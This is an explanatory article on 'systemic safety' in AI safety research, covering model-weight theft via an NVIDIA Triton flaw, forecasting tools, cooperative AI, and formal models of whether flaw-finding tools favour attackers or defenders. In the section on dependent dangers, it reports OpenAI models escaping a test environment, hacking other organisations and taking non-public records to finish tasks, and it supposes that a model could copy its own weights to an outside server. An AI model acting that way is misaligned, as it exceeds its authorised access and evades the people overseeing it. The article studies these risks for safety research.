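# Systemic safety: machine learning for cyberdefense, institutional decision-making and cooperation

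## What systemic safety is and where the idea came from

Systemic safety is a branch of AI safety research that uses machine learning (ML) to reduce dangers in the setting where people build and use AI systems, rather than in the systems themselves. Four ML researchers set out the area in a 2021 paper, and three examples have since become standard: defending computers against attack, helping leaders forecast and make decisions, and building AI systems that cooperate.

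Even if a language model refuses dangerous requests and passes every safety test, a thief could retrain a stolen copy to answer what the original refuses. To serve customers, a company might load the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) onto servers running Triton, an open-source program from the chip-maker NVIDIA that routes each user's request to the right model. In 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found that an attacker could take over such a server without a password. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes how the attacker gets Triton's Python component to leak a small piece of internal information, then builds on that leak to run any code they choose on the server. Wiz listed theft of the model among the likely consequences, according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Triton Vulnerabilities Could Let Attackers Hijack AI Inference Servers*.

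The theft is hypothetical. GCVE's public database entry for one of the flaws, *CVE-2025-23319* (2025), listed no exploitation as of 6 August 2025. But serving models does expose their weights. *CloakLM* (2026) describes companies running their models on rented chips, in shared data centres and at scattered sites, where the same weights stay unchanged through millions of requests.

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. One of the three in Triton let a request write data outside the memory meant for it. Until Wiz reported them, the flaws were *zero-days*, vulnerabilities unknown to the software's makers. An *exploit* is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability to attack. A *patch* is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability, and OSV's *CVE-2025-23319* (2025) lists version 25.07 as the first with the fix. A patch protects users only once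 they install it, so a company that stayed on an older version remained open to attack after the flaw became public. Wiz had told NVIDIA in May, about three months before the OSV record appeared. *Coordinated disclosure* is the practice of telling maintainers about a flaw in private and giving them time to fix it before publication.

### The 2021 proposal

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), by Dan Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt of UC Berkeley, Nicholas Carlini of Google and John Schulman of OpenAI, sorted the field's technical problems into four areas. Robustness research tries to build models that withstand adversaries and extremely unusual events. Monitoring research looks for malicious use, unreliable predictions and unexpected abilities. Alignment research tries to build models that represent and safely pursue human values, which are hard to specify. Systemic safety research uses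 ML to address "contextual hazards that may decisively cause ML systems to fail or be misdirected".

A contextual hazard is a danger that lies in a model's surroundings, such as the Triton flaw or a leader who misreads a warning in a crisis. A footnote in the paper illustrates the division with a wet floor. A warning sign keeps people off the floor, which corresponds to monitoring. Young adults are hurt less by a fall than elderly people are, which corresponds to robustness. A fan dries the floor, which corresponds to systemic safety.

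Under this definition, the hazard must lie outside the model and the remedy must use ML. A treaty, an ordinary security audit or a better lock on the server room would not count as systemic safety. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that policy and governance work would be integral to safe deployment, but they kept to experimental ML research because they expected most of their readers to be ML researchers. The boundary therefore reflects their audience more than any finding about which remedies work best.

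Two problems received full subsections. The one on cybersecurity contained a fairly concrete list of things to build:

- detectors for intruders, impersonators and hidden malicious code;
- models of how a program normally behaves, which could raise an alarm when it sends data it should not;
- systems that predict the next phase of an attack under way, with scores for how early and how accurately they warn;
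- tools that find vulnerabilities in code and, as code-writing models improved, patch them too.

The authors thought that attack and defence might become less alike in future, and that researchers should therefore work on techniques that are "clearly defensive". They also called the severity of the threat speculative and noted that very little research on deep learning for cybersecurity existed at the time.

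The other subsection dealt with the judgement of political leaders and military command centres, and described its approach as speculative. It discussed two kinds of tool. A forecasting system would assign probabilities to events in the coming months or years, such as an epidemic or a border clash. Its users would judge it partly by its *calibration*, which is how closely its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 70% of the events to which it gives a 70% probability should occur. An advisory system would work on questions nobody had yet framed. It would find similar past cases, show how often they had ended badly, name people whom a decision affects, and suggest options. The paper warned that leaders might rely too heavily on a good forecaster, or take bigger risks because they had one.

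The paper mentioned cooperation in one sentence rather than giving it a third subsection. It called its list non-exhaustive and named two possible additions, in a sentence each. One was auditing tools to help regulators regulate ML systems. The other was using ML to help parties cooperate, which "may emerge as a research area".

### How cooperation became the third strand

In 2022, less than a year after the 2021 paper, Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside published a series of online posts called *Pragmatic AI Safety*. The fifth post went through the paper's problems again for a different readership. The paper had been written for academics, many of whom, they explained, would not have welcomed a full discussion of existential risk, meaning risks that could permanently destroy humanity's prospects. The post judged each problem by its relevance to existential risk. It made cooperative AI a separate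 area alongside cyberdefence and decision-making, and dropped auditing tools. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) listed the same three areas.

The new strand addresses *social dilemmas*, situations in which each party gains by not cooperating, yet all are worse off if nobody cooperates. For example, each fishing crew on a shared lake does better by catching more, but if every crew does so, the fish run out. Hendrycks and Woodside wanted methods that help groups of AI systems, or of AI systems and people, avoid or escape these dilemmas. They suggested agents with a built-in disposition to help strangers and return favours, and reputation systems for AI agents. They also warned that skill at cooperating may help a group engage in *collusion*, which is cooperation at the expense of those outside the group. One criticism they recorded was that cooperation and collusion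 are too closely linked for the research to be worth pursuing.

Both 2022 texts rate each strand on a scale of one to three, and the ratings agree:

| Strand | Importance | Neglect by other researchers | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML for cyberdefence | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| ML for leaders' decision-making | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Cooperative AI | 3 | 3 | 1 |

These are rough estimates by the people who were promoting the agenda. They expected the least progress on the strand they thought most important, because experiments in which several AI agents make long chains of decisions were hard to do well. They also gave forecasting a lower tractability rating because it was fairly far beyond the models of the day. Those judgements predate ChatGPT, and the tractability column is now the most dated part of the table.

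The online ML Safety Course's *Schedule*, from around the start of 2023, includes a unit on systemic safety with one lecture on each of the three strands. The cyberdefence lecture covers the detection of intruders and malicious programs, automated patching, and fuzzing, which means feeding a program masses of malformed input until something breaks. Fuzzing is hard to reconcile with the rule that the research be clearly defensive, since attackers can use it just as well to find a way in. The 2022 texts had tried to rule out "automated penetration testers", programs that probe a system by attacking it. The 2021 paper had asked for programs that find flaws so that somebody can patch them, which are very close to what the 2022 texts tried to exclude.

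The examples had changed by the time of the textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2025). In it, Hendrycks names three uses of AI under systemic safety: defence against cyber-attacks, protection against pandemics, and a better information environment. The pandemic tools include early detection of outbreaks from waste water and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. In 2022 Hendrycks and Mazeika had already mentioned detecting biological hazards, but as a job for anomaly detectors, which they counted as monitoring. The information tools include fact-checking and watermarks for AI-generated content, and still include forecasting for decision-makers. The review answers on the book's website, AI Safety Book's *Systemic Safety*, reduce the list to pandemics, cyber-attacks and disinformation. Cooperation has moved to another chapter, which the outline in Center for AI Safety's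 *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* calls "Collective Action Problems".

The definition changed along with the examples. In the 2021 definition, the research protects the AI system from dangers in its surroundings. The textbook's summary table instead describes work that makes societies "more robust against harms that AI systems might cause". Both concerns were present from the start, since the 2021 paper already warned of AI-assisted hacking of power grids, but the emphasis has changed. The requirement that the research use machine learning has also loosened. Hendrycks writes in the textbook that ventilation, germicidal lamps and stocks of masks might be worth more than any digital tool.

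Other groups have developed similar ideas under other names, so a literature search for "systemic safety" alone will miss much of the work. For example, Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), has a section on "societal readiness" whose examples include rapid patching of critical infrastructure and early detection of pandemics.

### Three uses of the word "systemic"

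A search for "systemic safety" will also turn up work on other subjects. In the research agenda, "systemic" comes from safety engineering, where accidents have causes beyond the part that broke. Hendrycks and Mazeika define a systemic hazard as one that arises from the wider social and technical system around a machine, including its operators' safety culture and management.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, uses "systemic AI safety" to mean protecting the sectors and services that adopt AI, and has funded grants under that title. This meaning overlaps with the research agenda, but it can include projects that don't use ML as a remedy.

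In the European Union's AI Act of 2024, "systemic risk" is a legal category for risks that come from the most capable general-purpose models (those that can serve many different tasks) and that could spread widely through the European market. As adopted, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its developer then has extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents.

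The meanings differ widely when applied to a hospital that uses an AI system to sort emergency patients. A researcher following the 2021 agenda might build an ML tool that detects intruders on the hospital's network. Someone working on systemic AI safety in the British sense might study whether nurses stop questioning the system's advice, and what happens to the wards when it fails. The European category depends on how capable the underlying model is, and hardly at all on the hospital. Models in that category must have adequate cybersecurity, as must their physical infrastructure, so European law also addresses the theft of model weights.

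### What could show that it works

The 2021 paper was an agenda and reported no experiments. The evidence that now bears on it varies widely in type and strength. Formal models, mostly from economics and game theory, can show which conditions decide the outcome when attackers and defenders get the same tool, or when selfish agents interact repeatedly, but not whether those conditions hold in the real world.

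Controlled tests come closer, because competition organisers who plant flaws in a program know exactly how many a machine has missed. Forecasting is harder to test fairly. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed asking a system to predict pivotal past events using only data from before them, but a language model may have read about the outcomes in training, in which case its score would partly measure memory. Experiments with groups of agents are also imperfect tests, because an agent that shares fish in a simulated lake may behave differently when money is at stake.

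Evidence from real use carries the most weight where it exists, and there is a good deal of it for cyberdefence. Even there, people can count the flaws they find and patch, but they can't directly observe the attacks this prevents, which are the real aim. Funding programmes show what a government thought worth paying for and, after some years, what it got. Some questions have hardly any data, such as whether better defensive AI speeds up a race between developers. Answers to these have to rest on expert opinion, and the experts' reasons deserve more attention than the number who hold each view.

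## The argument that a model's surroundings decide its safety

The case for systemic safety rests on the idea that a good model isn't enough. Hendrycks and colleagues argued in 2021 that AI systems are more likely to fail, or to serve the wrong ends, when the setting around them is insecure or turbulent. They spent only a few paragraphs on this, and the two 2022 texts filled in more of the reasoning. In steps, the argument is roughly:

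1. A model that behaves as its developers intended can still play a part in serious harm, because of what surrounds it.
2. This harm makes up a substantial part of the total risk from AI.
3. Research that uses ML can reduce it.

Therefore, some AI safety research should use ML to make those surroundings safer.

The conclusion is modest. Someone could accept all three premises and still think that most safety researchers should work on the models themselves.

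### How a sound model can still do harm

The simplest case is the theft of a model's weights, since the thief can retrain the copy. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that spreading a stolen model, unlike a stolen bomb, might take no more than copying and pasting. A hacker could also take control of a model where it runs. Hendrycks and Woodside wrote that alignment would matter very little if people or other AI systems could hack a model and make it pursue goals its developers did not intend.

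People can also redirect a sound model without breaking into anything. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) gives the example of a model that explains how a computer system is built, interprets its logs and adapts existing code to it. Each request is ordinary, but together the answers may give an attacker the one piece of help they lacked. This case supports the first premise less clearly than theft does, because a better model might notice the pattern and stop helping.

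Hendrycks and Mazeika also had a less direct reason to work on cyberdefence. Large automated attacks on power grids and other infrastructure could raise tension between great powers. That tension would push them to look for devastating new weapons, some of which would use AI. Each step is plausible, but if each had a 50% chance of following from the one before, all three would happen only one time in eight.

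Harm can also come from leaders who misjudge a crisis. Hendrycks and colleagues compared AI with nuclear weapons, a dependable technology that still came close to causing catastrophe several times during the Cold War because of misunderstanding and political turmoil. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes one of these near misses. In October 1962, US warships dropped small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine near Cuba to the surface. The crew had no radio contact and did not know whether war had begun. A ventilator had broken, and parts of the submarine had reached 60°C. The captain and the political officer agreed to fire a nuclear torpedo, and on any other submarine there, their agreement would have been enough to launch it. But Vasili Arkhipov, who commanded the flotilla, happened to be on board and persuaded the captain to wait for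 orders.

Nothing was wrong with the torpedo, so the story shows that a reliable technology can be very dangerous in the wrong situation. It is weaker evidence that forecasting tools would help, because the submarine had no radio link and no adviser in Moscow could have reached it. Leaders may also ask an AI for advice, which they cannot do with a warhead. A flaw in the model could then cause the misjudgement, and the harm would not come from the surroundings alone.

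Finally, several sound models may do harm together. Suppose two AI dispatchers each control one ambulance and want to save as many people as possible. Two accidents happen at once, the dispatchers can't communicate, and both send their ambulance to the worse accident. Nobody helps the people at the other one. The dispatchers have identical goals, and the number of deaths depends only on how bad the neglected accident was. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) argues more generally that capable, aligned agents with almost the same objectives may still produce arbitrarily bad outcomes.

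Whether this counts as harm from sound models depends on what "aligned" means. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) treats alignment as matching a specification of how one agent should behave, and an agent could match it perfectly while taking part in a collective disaster. If "aligned" also included coordinating well with others, the dispatchers would be flawed by definition, but somebody would still have to teach them to coordinate.

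The argument has less experimental support than theoretical support. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* collects studies in which safety training and shared goals failed to produce good group behaviour, but none of them established that each agent was perfectly aligned beforehand. The question has also received little attention. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of literature on AI safety and AI ethics, found only six papers that engaged across the two fields with the idea that safe individual systems may not make a safe group, making it the rarest theme in the review.

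One possible case is enough to establish the first premise, and theft is one. The second premise is about how much of the total risk comes this way, and a possible case, or even a real near miss, gives hardly any idea of that.

### How much risk a perfect model would leave

Nobody has measured these risks, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that over some period there is a 4% chance of serious harm through a model's own flaws, a 3% chance through theft or hijacking, and a 3% chance through misjudgement in a crisis. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.96 × 0.97 × 0.97, or about 90.3%, so the chance of at least one is about 9.7%.

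A perfect model would remove the 4% risk but leave the other two risks, at 3% each. The chance of avoiding both is 0.97 × 0.97, or about 94.1%, so a risk of about 5.9% would remain. Perfecting the model would remove only about two-fifths of the total risk. The example leaves out harm from several models interacting. Adding a 3% risk for that would raise the remaining risk to about 8.7%.

The result depends heavily on the risk assigned to the model's own flaws. If that risk were 40%, the total would be about 44%, and a perfect model would reduce it to the same 5.9%. A researcher who believes the risk is near 40% has good reason to put most effort into the model, even while agreeing that 5.9% is far too high. The example doesn't establish which estimate is closer to the truth.

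### When one danger causes another

The calculation also assumed that the dangers are independent, but Hendrycks and Mazeika say that hazards are "neither isolated nor independent". Recent incidents support their claim. In July, O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* that OpenAI's systems had broken out of a testing environment and hacked into another AI company. In October, Kovacs (2026) described in *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* how OpenAI models assigned to look up public data broke into live systems and took non-public records.

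In these incidents the model did the hacking, whereas the example was about attacks on the model. But a model that can break into other systems might also copy its own weights to an outside server, or make it easier for someone else to steal them.

Suppose that misaligned models cause two of the three percentage points of risk from theft and hijacking, and outsiders cause the remaining one. The two points already belong to the 4% risk from the model's own flaws, so the total falls to about 7.8%. Suppose also that in those cases the model would do no harm if it couldn't break through the security around it. The invented numbers then come out as follows:

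| What people fix | Risk if the dangers are independent | Risk if misaligned models cause most thefts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.7% | 7.8% |
| The model | 5.9% | 4.0% |
| Security | 6.9% | 4.9% |
| Both | 3.0% | 3.0% |

A perfect model now removes about half of the risk rather than two-fifths. If nobody has fixed the model, perfect security removes almost the same amount of risk in both columns, a little under three points. Security removes less only when the model is already perfect, about one point in the right-hand column instead of about three. So this kind of dependence weakens the case for security work mainly for people who expect alignment research to succeed. If that research falls short, security is a second barrier against a misbehaving model.

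Hendrycks and Mazeika write the risk from a given hazard as hazard × exposure × vulnerability, where "hazard" means how severe and common the danger is. To reduce the risk from a leak, a chemical plant's owners can use less dangerous chemicals (hazard), build far from homes (exposure) or give the workers protective clothing (vulnerability). The multiplication signs are meant loosely, to show that the factors interact. Taken literally, the formula implies that halving any one factor halves the risk, so better security can offset part of a model's flaws. It also implies that a perfect model removes only the risk from its own flaws, because an outside thief is a separate hazard.

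The surroundings can also cause several dangers at once. The 2023 overview by Hendrycks and colleagues describes a race between companies in which one of them cuts spending on information security, its model leaks, and someone with bad intentions uses it. The same pressure might lead the company to skip safety tests. In an extreme case, theft and crisis would always occur together, and only when the model's flaws also do harm, so the total risk would be 4%. A perfect model would still leave a 3% risk if the race causes all three harms, but no risk if the model's flaws cause the other two. The three harms would coincide equally often in both cases, so even with good statistics on past disasters, people might not know what to fix unless they also knew what caused each harm.

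### Objections from the people who proposed it

In their 2022 post, Hendrycks and Woodside listed criticisms of each strand and left most unanswered. Some can be answered with the pair's own reasons for the work, though not all of these answers are convincing.

A critic of cyberdefence might say that keeping AI out of the wrong hands is "just realpolitik". If nobody can make a powerful model safe, it is about equally dangerous whoever holds it, and guarding it achieves little. The best reply is that the number of holders matters as well as their character. If each holder had an independent 4% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one of ten holders would cause one is about one in three. The reply fails if disaster is nearly certain with the first holder. It also weakens if reckless groups can build similar models themselves, as Hendrycks and Woodside conceded when they rated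 the importance of the work, because security might then only delay the danger.

Another criticism is that companies should protect particular models, but that better security in general isn't useful. On this view, if nuclear weapons are not much of an existential risk, a third world war probably isn't either, which would weaken the argument about cyberattacks and great-power conflict. The Triton flaw showed that companies run their models on widely used software, but that is a reason to secure the software AI companies use, not a hospital's billing program, which holds no model weights. The 2026 incidents suggest a better reply. OpenAI's models broke into other organisations' systems, and if AI agents sometimes attack whatever they can reach, ordinary security everywhere limits the damage.

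The objection to forecasting comes from the writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who argues in *Antifragile* that people who rely on forecasts become more exposed to rare disasters and feel safer than they are. Statistics partly support this. A catastrophe with a 1% chance of happening each year has about a 74% chance of being absent from 30 years of records, and one with a 3% chance each year has about a 40% chance of being absent. A forecaster could therefore be wrong by a factor of three, and 30 years without the event would do little to reveal the error. Hendrycks and Woodside themselves noted that testing forecasts of rare disasters would need decades of historical data.

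Hendrycks and colleagues offered two partial answers in 2021. First, governments and military commands already base many decisions on human forecasts, so machine forecasts should be compared with those, and people have the same trouble with rare events. Second, the proposed advisory systems would also look for risks that nobody had thought to forecast. That seems a sensible response to Taleb, but it is hard to score a system on the dangers it failed to mention, and leaders who consulted one might feel even safer despite those omissions.

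Besides the worry about collusion, Hendrycks and Woodside recorded the criticism that cooperative AI connects agents more closely and so lets failures spread faster. In the 2010 Flash Crash, for example, automated trading systems overreacted to odd market movements and created a feedback loop that wiped out a trillion dollars of share value within minutes. However, *Institutional AI* (2026) argues that sparse connections limit the spread of problems but also make it harder for a group to correct its mistakes. The criticism is therefore more a reason to link agents carefully than to give up on cooperation.

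Hendrycks and Woodside also thought that cooperating AI systems could rein in one that seeks power, provided that their combined power is greater, and that this benefit might outweigh the danger. They observed that the person with the highest IQ does not rule the world. The comparison is only mildly reassuring, because AI systems might differ in ability far more than people do, and they acknowledged that small advantages can become decisive in some environments.

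### Problems that ML tools may not reach

Argument alone gives the least support to the third premise, that ML research can reduce these dangers. In the 2021 paper, Hendrycks and colleagues conceded that "techno-solutionism", the habit of treating social problems as technical ones, has limitations. For example, two governments racing to deploy military AI might both accurately forecast that the race will end badly, but both may carry on if neither trusts the other to stop. A more accurate forecast won't change that. A treaty with inspections might, although ML could perhaps make the inspections cheaper.

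Hendrycks and Mazeika's account of how accidents happen makes the concession look larger. They list many contributing factors, including competition, regulation, the resources of safety teams and the awareness of leaders. They also quote the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's view that the most important thing to fix is safety culture, meaning the attitudes and beliefs about safety of the people who create a system. They think good research can improve that culture among ML researchers, for instance by setting precedents and making safety problems concrete. But this effect is slow and indirect, and other kinds of safety research could have it too.

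They also reject the demand that researchers show how their work would directly prevent a disaster. They argue that accidents in complex systems have many interacting causes, and that a search for one root cause misses most of them. This describes accidents reasonably well, but it makes the third premise hard to test, since researchers could claim that almost any project improves some indirect factor.

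Their partial remedy is a questionnaire for researchers, the "X-Risk Sheet". Researchers list the indirect factors their project affects, describe a future scenario in which the work could prevent a sudden, large-scale loss of life, and explain how it might make matters worse. This could expose a project with no plausible purpose, but the answers are the researchers' own predictions. To find out whether a tool reduces the danger, somebody has to check whether it finds flaws before attackers do, or whether officials who use it make better decisions.

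## Formal models of whether better tools favour attackers or defenders

Tools that find software flaws, such as those used for fuzzing, can help attackers as well as defenders, because attackers can exploit the same flaws that defenders want to fix. The *offence–defence balance* describes whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more overall. In mathematical models, this balance depends mainly on how quickly users install fixes and how quickly new code introduces flaws.

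### When both sides search harder

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. The balance between them may shift. For example, a country that can afford a wall along only half its border has little protection, because invaders can go around it. With twice the money it can wall the whole border, and doubling the invaders' budget may not make up for that. Some earlier writers had treated the balance as a fixed ratio, so that an attacker who needs $3 million to beat a defender's $1 million would need $6 million to beat $2 million.

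Instead of a ratio, Garfinkel and Dafoe used a function, F(A, D), which gives the success an attacker can expect after investing A against a defender who invests D. For cyberattacks, success is the number of zero-days the attacker ends up with, and investment is the number of flaws each side can expect to find. If the software has N flaws, the expected number of zero-days is:

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

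The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the fraction the defender misses. A flaw that both sides find doesn't count, because the defender fixes it. For software with 10 flaws and two sides that search equally hard, the formula gives:

| Flaws each side finds | Zero-days the attacker can expect |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 0.9 |
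| 10 | 0 |

As both sides put more effort into finding flaws, attackers gain until each side finds half of them, then lose ground because the defender misses so few. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. In the model, a better tool has the same effect as more effort, so a tool that both sides use could help attackers at first but leave them no flaws to exploit once it is good enough.

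They also worked out four conditions that together guarantee this pattern in any kind of conflict:

- A defender who fully covers a weak point stops the attack there, as a patch does.
- With enough investment, the defender can cover every weak point.
- With less investment, the attacker is likely to find somewhere the defender has left open.
- The attack fails if it fails everywhere, but achieves something if it succeeds anywhere.

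Missile attacks on a warship probably break the second condition. If the ship launches too many interceptors, they get in each other's way, so doubling the missiles on both sides doubles the number of hits.

The software model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that nobody adds new flaws, and that twice the effort finds twice as many flaws until none are left. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that the pattern still held when they relaxed the first and third assumptions. Defenders do better if the discoveries overlap more than chance would suggest, which could happen if both sides run the same tool. If both sides find exactly the same flaws, the attacker gets no zero-days.

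The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that attackers rarely rediscover the flaws defenders find, so defenders gain very little by searching. The model gives the same result when flaws are plentiful and searches are weak. If each side finds 10 flaws out of 1,000, the defender's search removes, on average, only 1% of the flaws the attacker would find. But Rescorla's conclusion would not hold for a tool that finds most of the flaws.

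Anthropic described a similar pattern in April 2026, when it gave a limited group of partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model skilled at finding flaws. The company expected defenders to benefit more in the long run but thought attackers might benefit first.

### The race to install fixes

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's one-round model, a flaw stops being useful to attackers as soon as the defender finds it. In reality, it stays useful until users install the patch. As an invented example, suppose defenders know of 1,000 flaws, attackers independently have a 2% chance of finding each one per month, and fixes take effect after L months. Attackers can then expect to find 1,000 × (1 − 0.98^L) flaws in time to use them. If a shared tool doubles their monthly chance to 4%, this rises to 1,000 × (1 − 0.96^L).

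| Months until fixes take effect | Flaws attackers find at 2% a month | Flaws attackers find at 4% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 59 | 115 |
| 6 | 114 | 217 |
| 24 | 384 | 625 |

With a six-month delay, the tool nearly doubles the number of flaws attackers can use. If the same tool also helped users install fixes within a month, the number would fall from 114 to 40. Defenders would have to halve the delay, to about three months, to keep the tool from increasing the number.

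The table covers only flaws that defenders already know about, but the tool would also reveal new ones. If defenders would otherwise have overlooked a flaw for two years, attackers searching at the old rate would have had a 38% chance of finding it in that time. With the tool, defenders would find it at once and fix it in six months, so attackers would have only a 22% chance even at the doubled rate. For every 1,000 known flaws, the tool would therefore have to reveal about 620 more to make up for the extra danger that attackers find the known ones. A six-month head start with the tool would let defenders fix all 1,000 known flaws before the attackers' rate went up. Anthropic gave much the same reason for restricting access to Mythos.

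The example is too favourable to defenders in one respect. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* points out that attackers can start exploiting a flaw once its patch is public, while many users are still updating. Suppose developers take one month to write the patches in private and users take another five to install them. If attackers worked out half of the remaining flaws in each of those five months, they would know 969 of the 1,000 by the time the last users had updated.

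*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) builds a more realistic model from published data on how long people take to write patches, install them and develop exploits. It estimates the share of systems open to attack by multiplying the share still unpatched by the chance that an exploit exists. That estimate rises to 41% after 55 days and is still 8.5% after a year. These figures apply to the 22% of flaws that become public before a patch is ready, so the average flaw is less dangerous.

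Writing patches faster made little difference in this model, because installing them took much longer, about 100 days for half of the systems. Installing patches five times faster lowered the peak by about a quarter, according to a one-page summary from Georgetown's CSET, *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*. If AI wrote exploits and patches instantly, 30% more systems would be exposed on day 100 than without it. Equal progress in writing exploits and patches would therefore favour attackers, because defenders still have to install their patches.

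Attackers may also attract other attackers. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi et al., 2026) models a growing crowd of attackers around each unpatched flaw. The expected number of attacks per flaw is finite only if the crowd's growth rate is lower than both the rate at which defenders discover flaws and the rate at which they patch them. In the paper's example, the crowd grows at a rate of 0.15, discovery runs at 0.25 and patching at an effective 0.20, which leads to an expected 34 attacks per flaw. Doubling the rates at which attackers arrive and defenders find and patch flaws raises the crowd's growth rate to 0.55, just above the new discovery rate of 0.50, and the expected number of attacks becomes infinite. This happens because a few flaws stay open for a very long time and the model sets no limit on the size of the crowd.

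This result depends heavily on which rates Cosandal and colleagues left unchanged. Each attacker in their model strikes once and then leaves, and they didn't increase the rate at which this happens. If AI doubled that rate as well, their formula would give about 7 attacks per flaw, far fewer than the original 34. If it doubled every rate in the model, including the arrival of new flaws, the answer would be 34 again, because the same events would happen twice as fast. The example gives good reason to think that equal improvements need not cancel out, but it is poor evidence about which side they favour.

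### Can defenders run out of flaws to fix?

Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, called the browser's defects "finite" after Mythos had searched it, and said defenders could at last find them all, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. If he is right, software such as Firefox could reach the bottom row of the first table.

Lohn and Jackson assumed that the rate of discovering flaws after t weeks of searching is proportional to t^−α, where a larger α means that new flaws become harder to find more quickly. If α is above 1, the search eventually stops finding new flaws. Simple fuzzers had values between 2 and 4, and found nothing new after a few months. For bug bounty hunters, α was about 0.4. With Lohn and Jackson's starting rate, such a group would find about 100 flaws in a program in the first year and about 400 within ten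 years. A program can't contain infinitely many flaws, but a more inventive searcher may take a very long time to find them all. An AI that searches like a fast fuzzer could therefore clean up a program before release, while one that searches like an inventive person might keep finding new flaws for years.

Developers also keep adding code. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, describes the stock of undiscovered flaws with a simple equation:

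change in stock = new flaws − flaws discovered − flaws removed in other ways

The last term covers cases such as a company retiring an old program. If there are no new flaws, discovery eventually empties the stock. Otherwise the stock settles at the level where flaws are removed as fast as new ones arrive. Suppose a program has 1,000 undiscovered flaws, new code adds 20 a month, and its developers find 2% of the stock, or 20 flaws, each month. With a tool that doubles this rate to 4%, they will at first find 40 flaws a month. As the stock shrinks towards 500, monthly discoveries fall back towards 20, so in the long run the developers have half as many hidden flaws but as much repair work as before.

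The years in between could be difficult. If the developers can fix only 25 flaws a month, their backlog of discovered but unfixed flaws grows for almost three years, to about 200, and takes more than eight years in total to clear. This happens even though they meet Faghani's condition for avoiding a permanent backlog, which is that repairs keep up with usable discoveries on average over the long run.

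Writing safer code would help more than searching faster. If new code added only 10 flaws a month, the stock of flaws would settle at 250 and developers would have 10 to fix each month. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (Schneier on Security, April 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that AI-made software was still generally full of flaws. But he thought that reliably secure AI code would give defenders an enormous advantage, and that flaw-finding tools could help train models to write it.

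Faghani also simulated attacks that spread between connected computer systems. In a network with a few heavily connected hubs, and with discovery eight times faster than normal, doubling the capacity for repairs gave a lower risk score (0.66) than weakening the links between systems by 60% (0.83). Faghani's abstract suggests instead that separating systems can work better than faster repair in such networks. The parameters were assumed rather than measured, so neither ranking deserves much confidence.

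### Advantages that come from the attacker's or defender's position

The formulas treat attackers and defenders as if they did the same job. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments for an attacker's advantage and nine for a defender's, then considers how AI might change each. The best-known argument is that attackers need to succeed only once. Lohn imagines a strong defensive AI that deals with a million possible flaws and methods of attack, and a weaker attacker that finds only a thousand. The attacker still has a way in if one of the thousand isn't among the million.

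The attacker's odds depend on how complete the defence is. Suppose the defender has found 99.9% of all flaws and the attacker finds 1,000 at random. The attacker still has about a 63% chance of finding at least one that the defender missed. The expected number of zero-days can therefore be a misleading measure of safety, because even an average as low as one may be enough to cause a disaster.

However, attackers often have to get past several defences in a row, which is one of Lohn's arguments that better tools favour defenders. If this attacker needs any three unpatched flaws rather than one, the chance of finding enough falls to about 8%. That chance would be zero if the stronger AI found every flaw the weaker one did.

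Defenders also control their own networks, so they can reconfigure them, monitor activity and run large models on their own machines. Lohn notes that a defender could easily scan a gigabyte of software for flaws, whereas an intruder who tried this inside the victim's network would risk detection. This advantage disappears for open-source software, which attackers can download and study on their own machines.

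Access to source code, the text that programmers write, helps defenders for a similar reason. Flaws are easier to find in source code than in the finished product, and makers of commercial software usually keep their source code private. Schneier expected that AI would soon be able to find flaws by analysing only the product, which would remove much of this protection. Makers would still find it easier than outsiders to write and test a fix.

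Defenders, however, have to keep their systems running. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded airlines in 2024, so organisations have good reason to test patches before installing them. An attacker whose exploit crashes can often try again. Lohn thought AI could help a lot by making people more confident that an update is safe, but did not conclude that AI would favour either side overall.

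### What the models leave out

Garfinkel and Dafoe count everyone who wants a flaw fixed as one defender, which hides large differences in resources. A software company may use the newest model to find and patch a flaw within days, but a hospital with two technicians still has to install the patch without interrupting care. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) focuses on organisations whose defences lag behind. A short average delay across all users does little to protect these organisations, because attackers can target the slowest.

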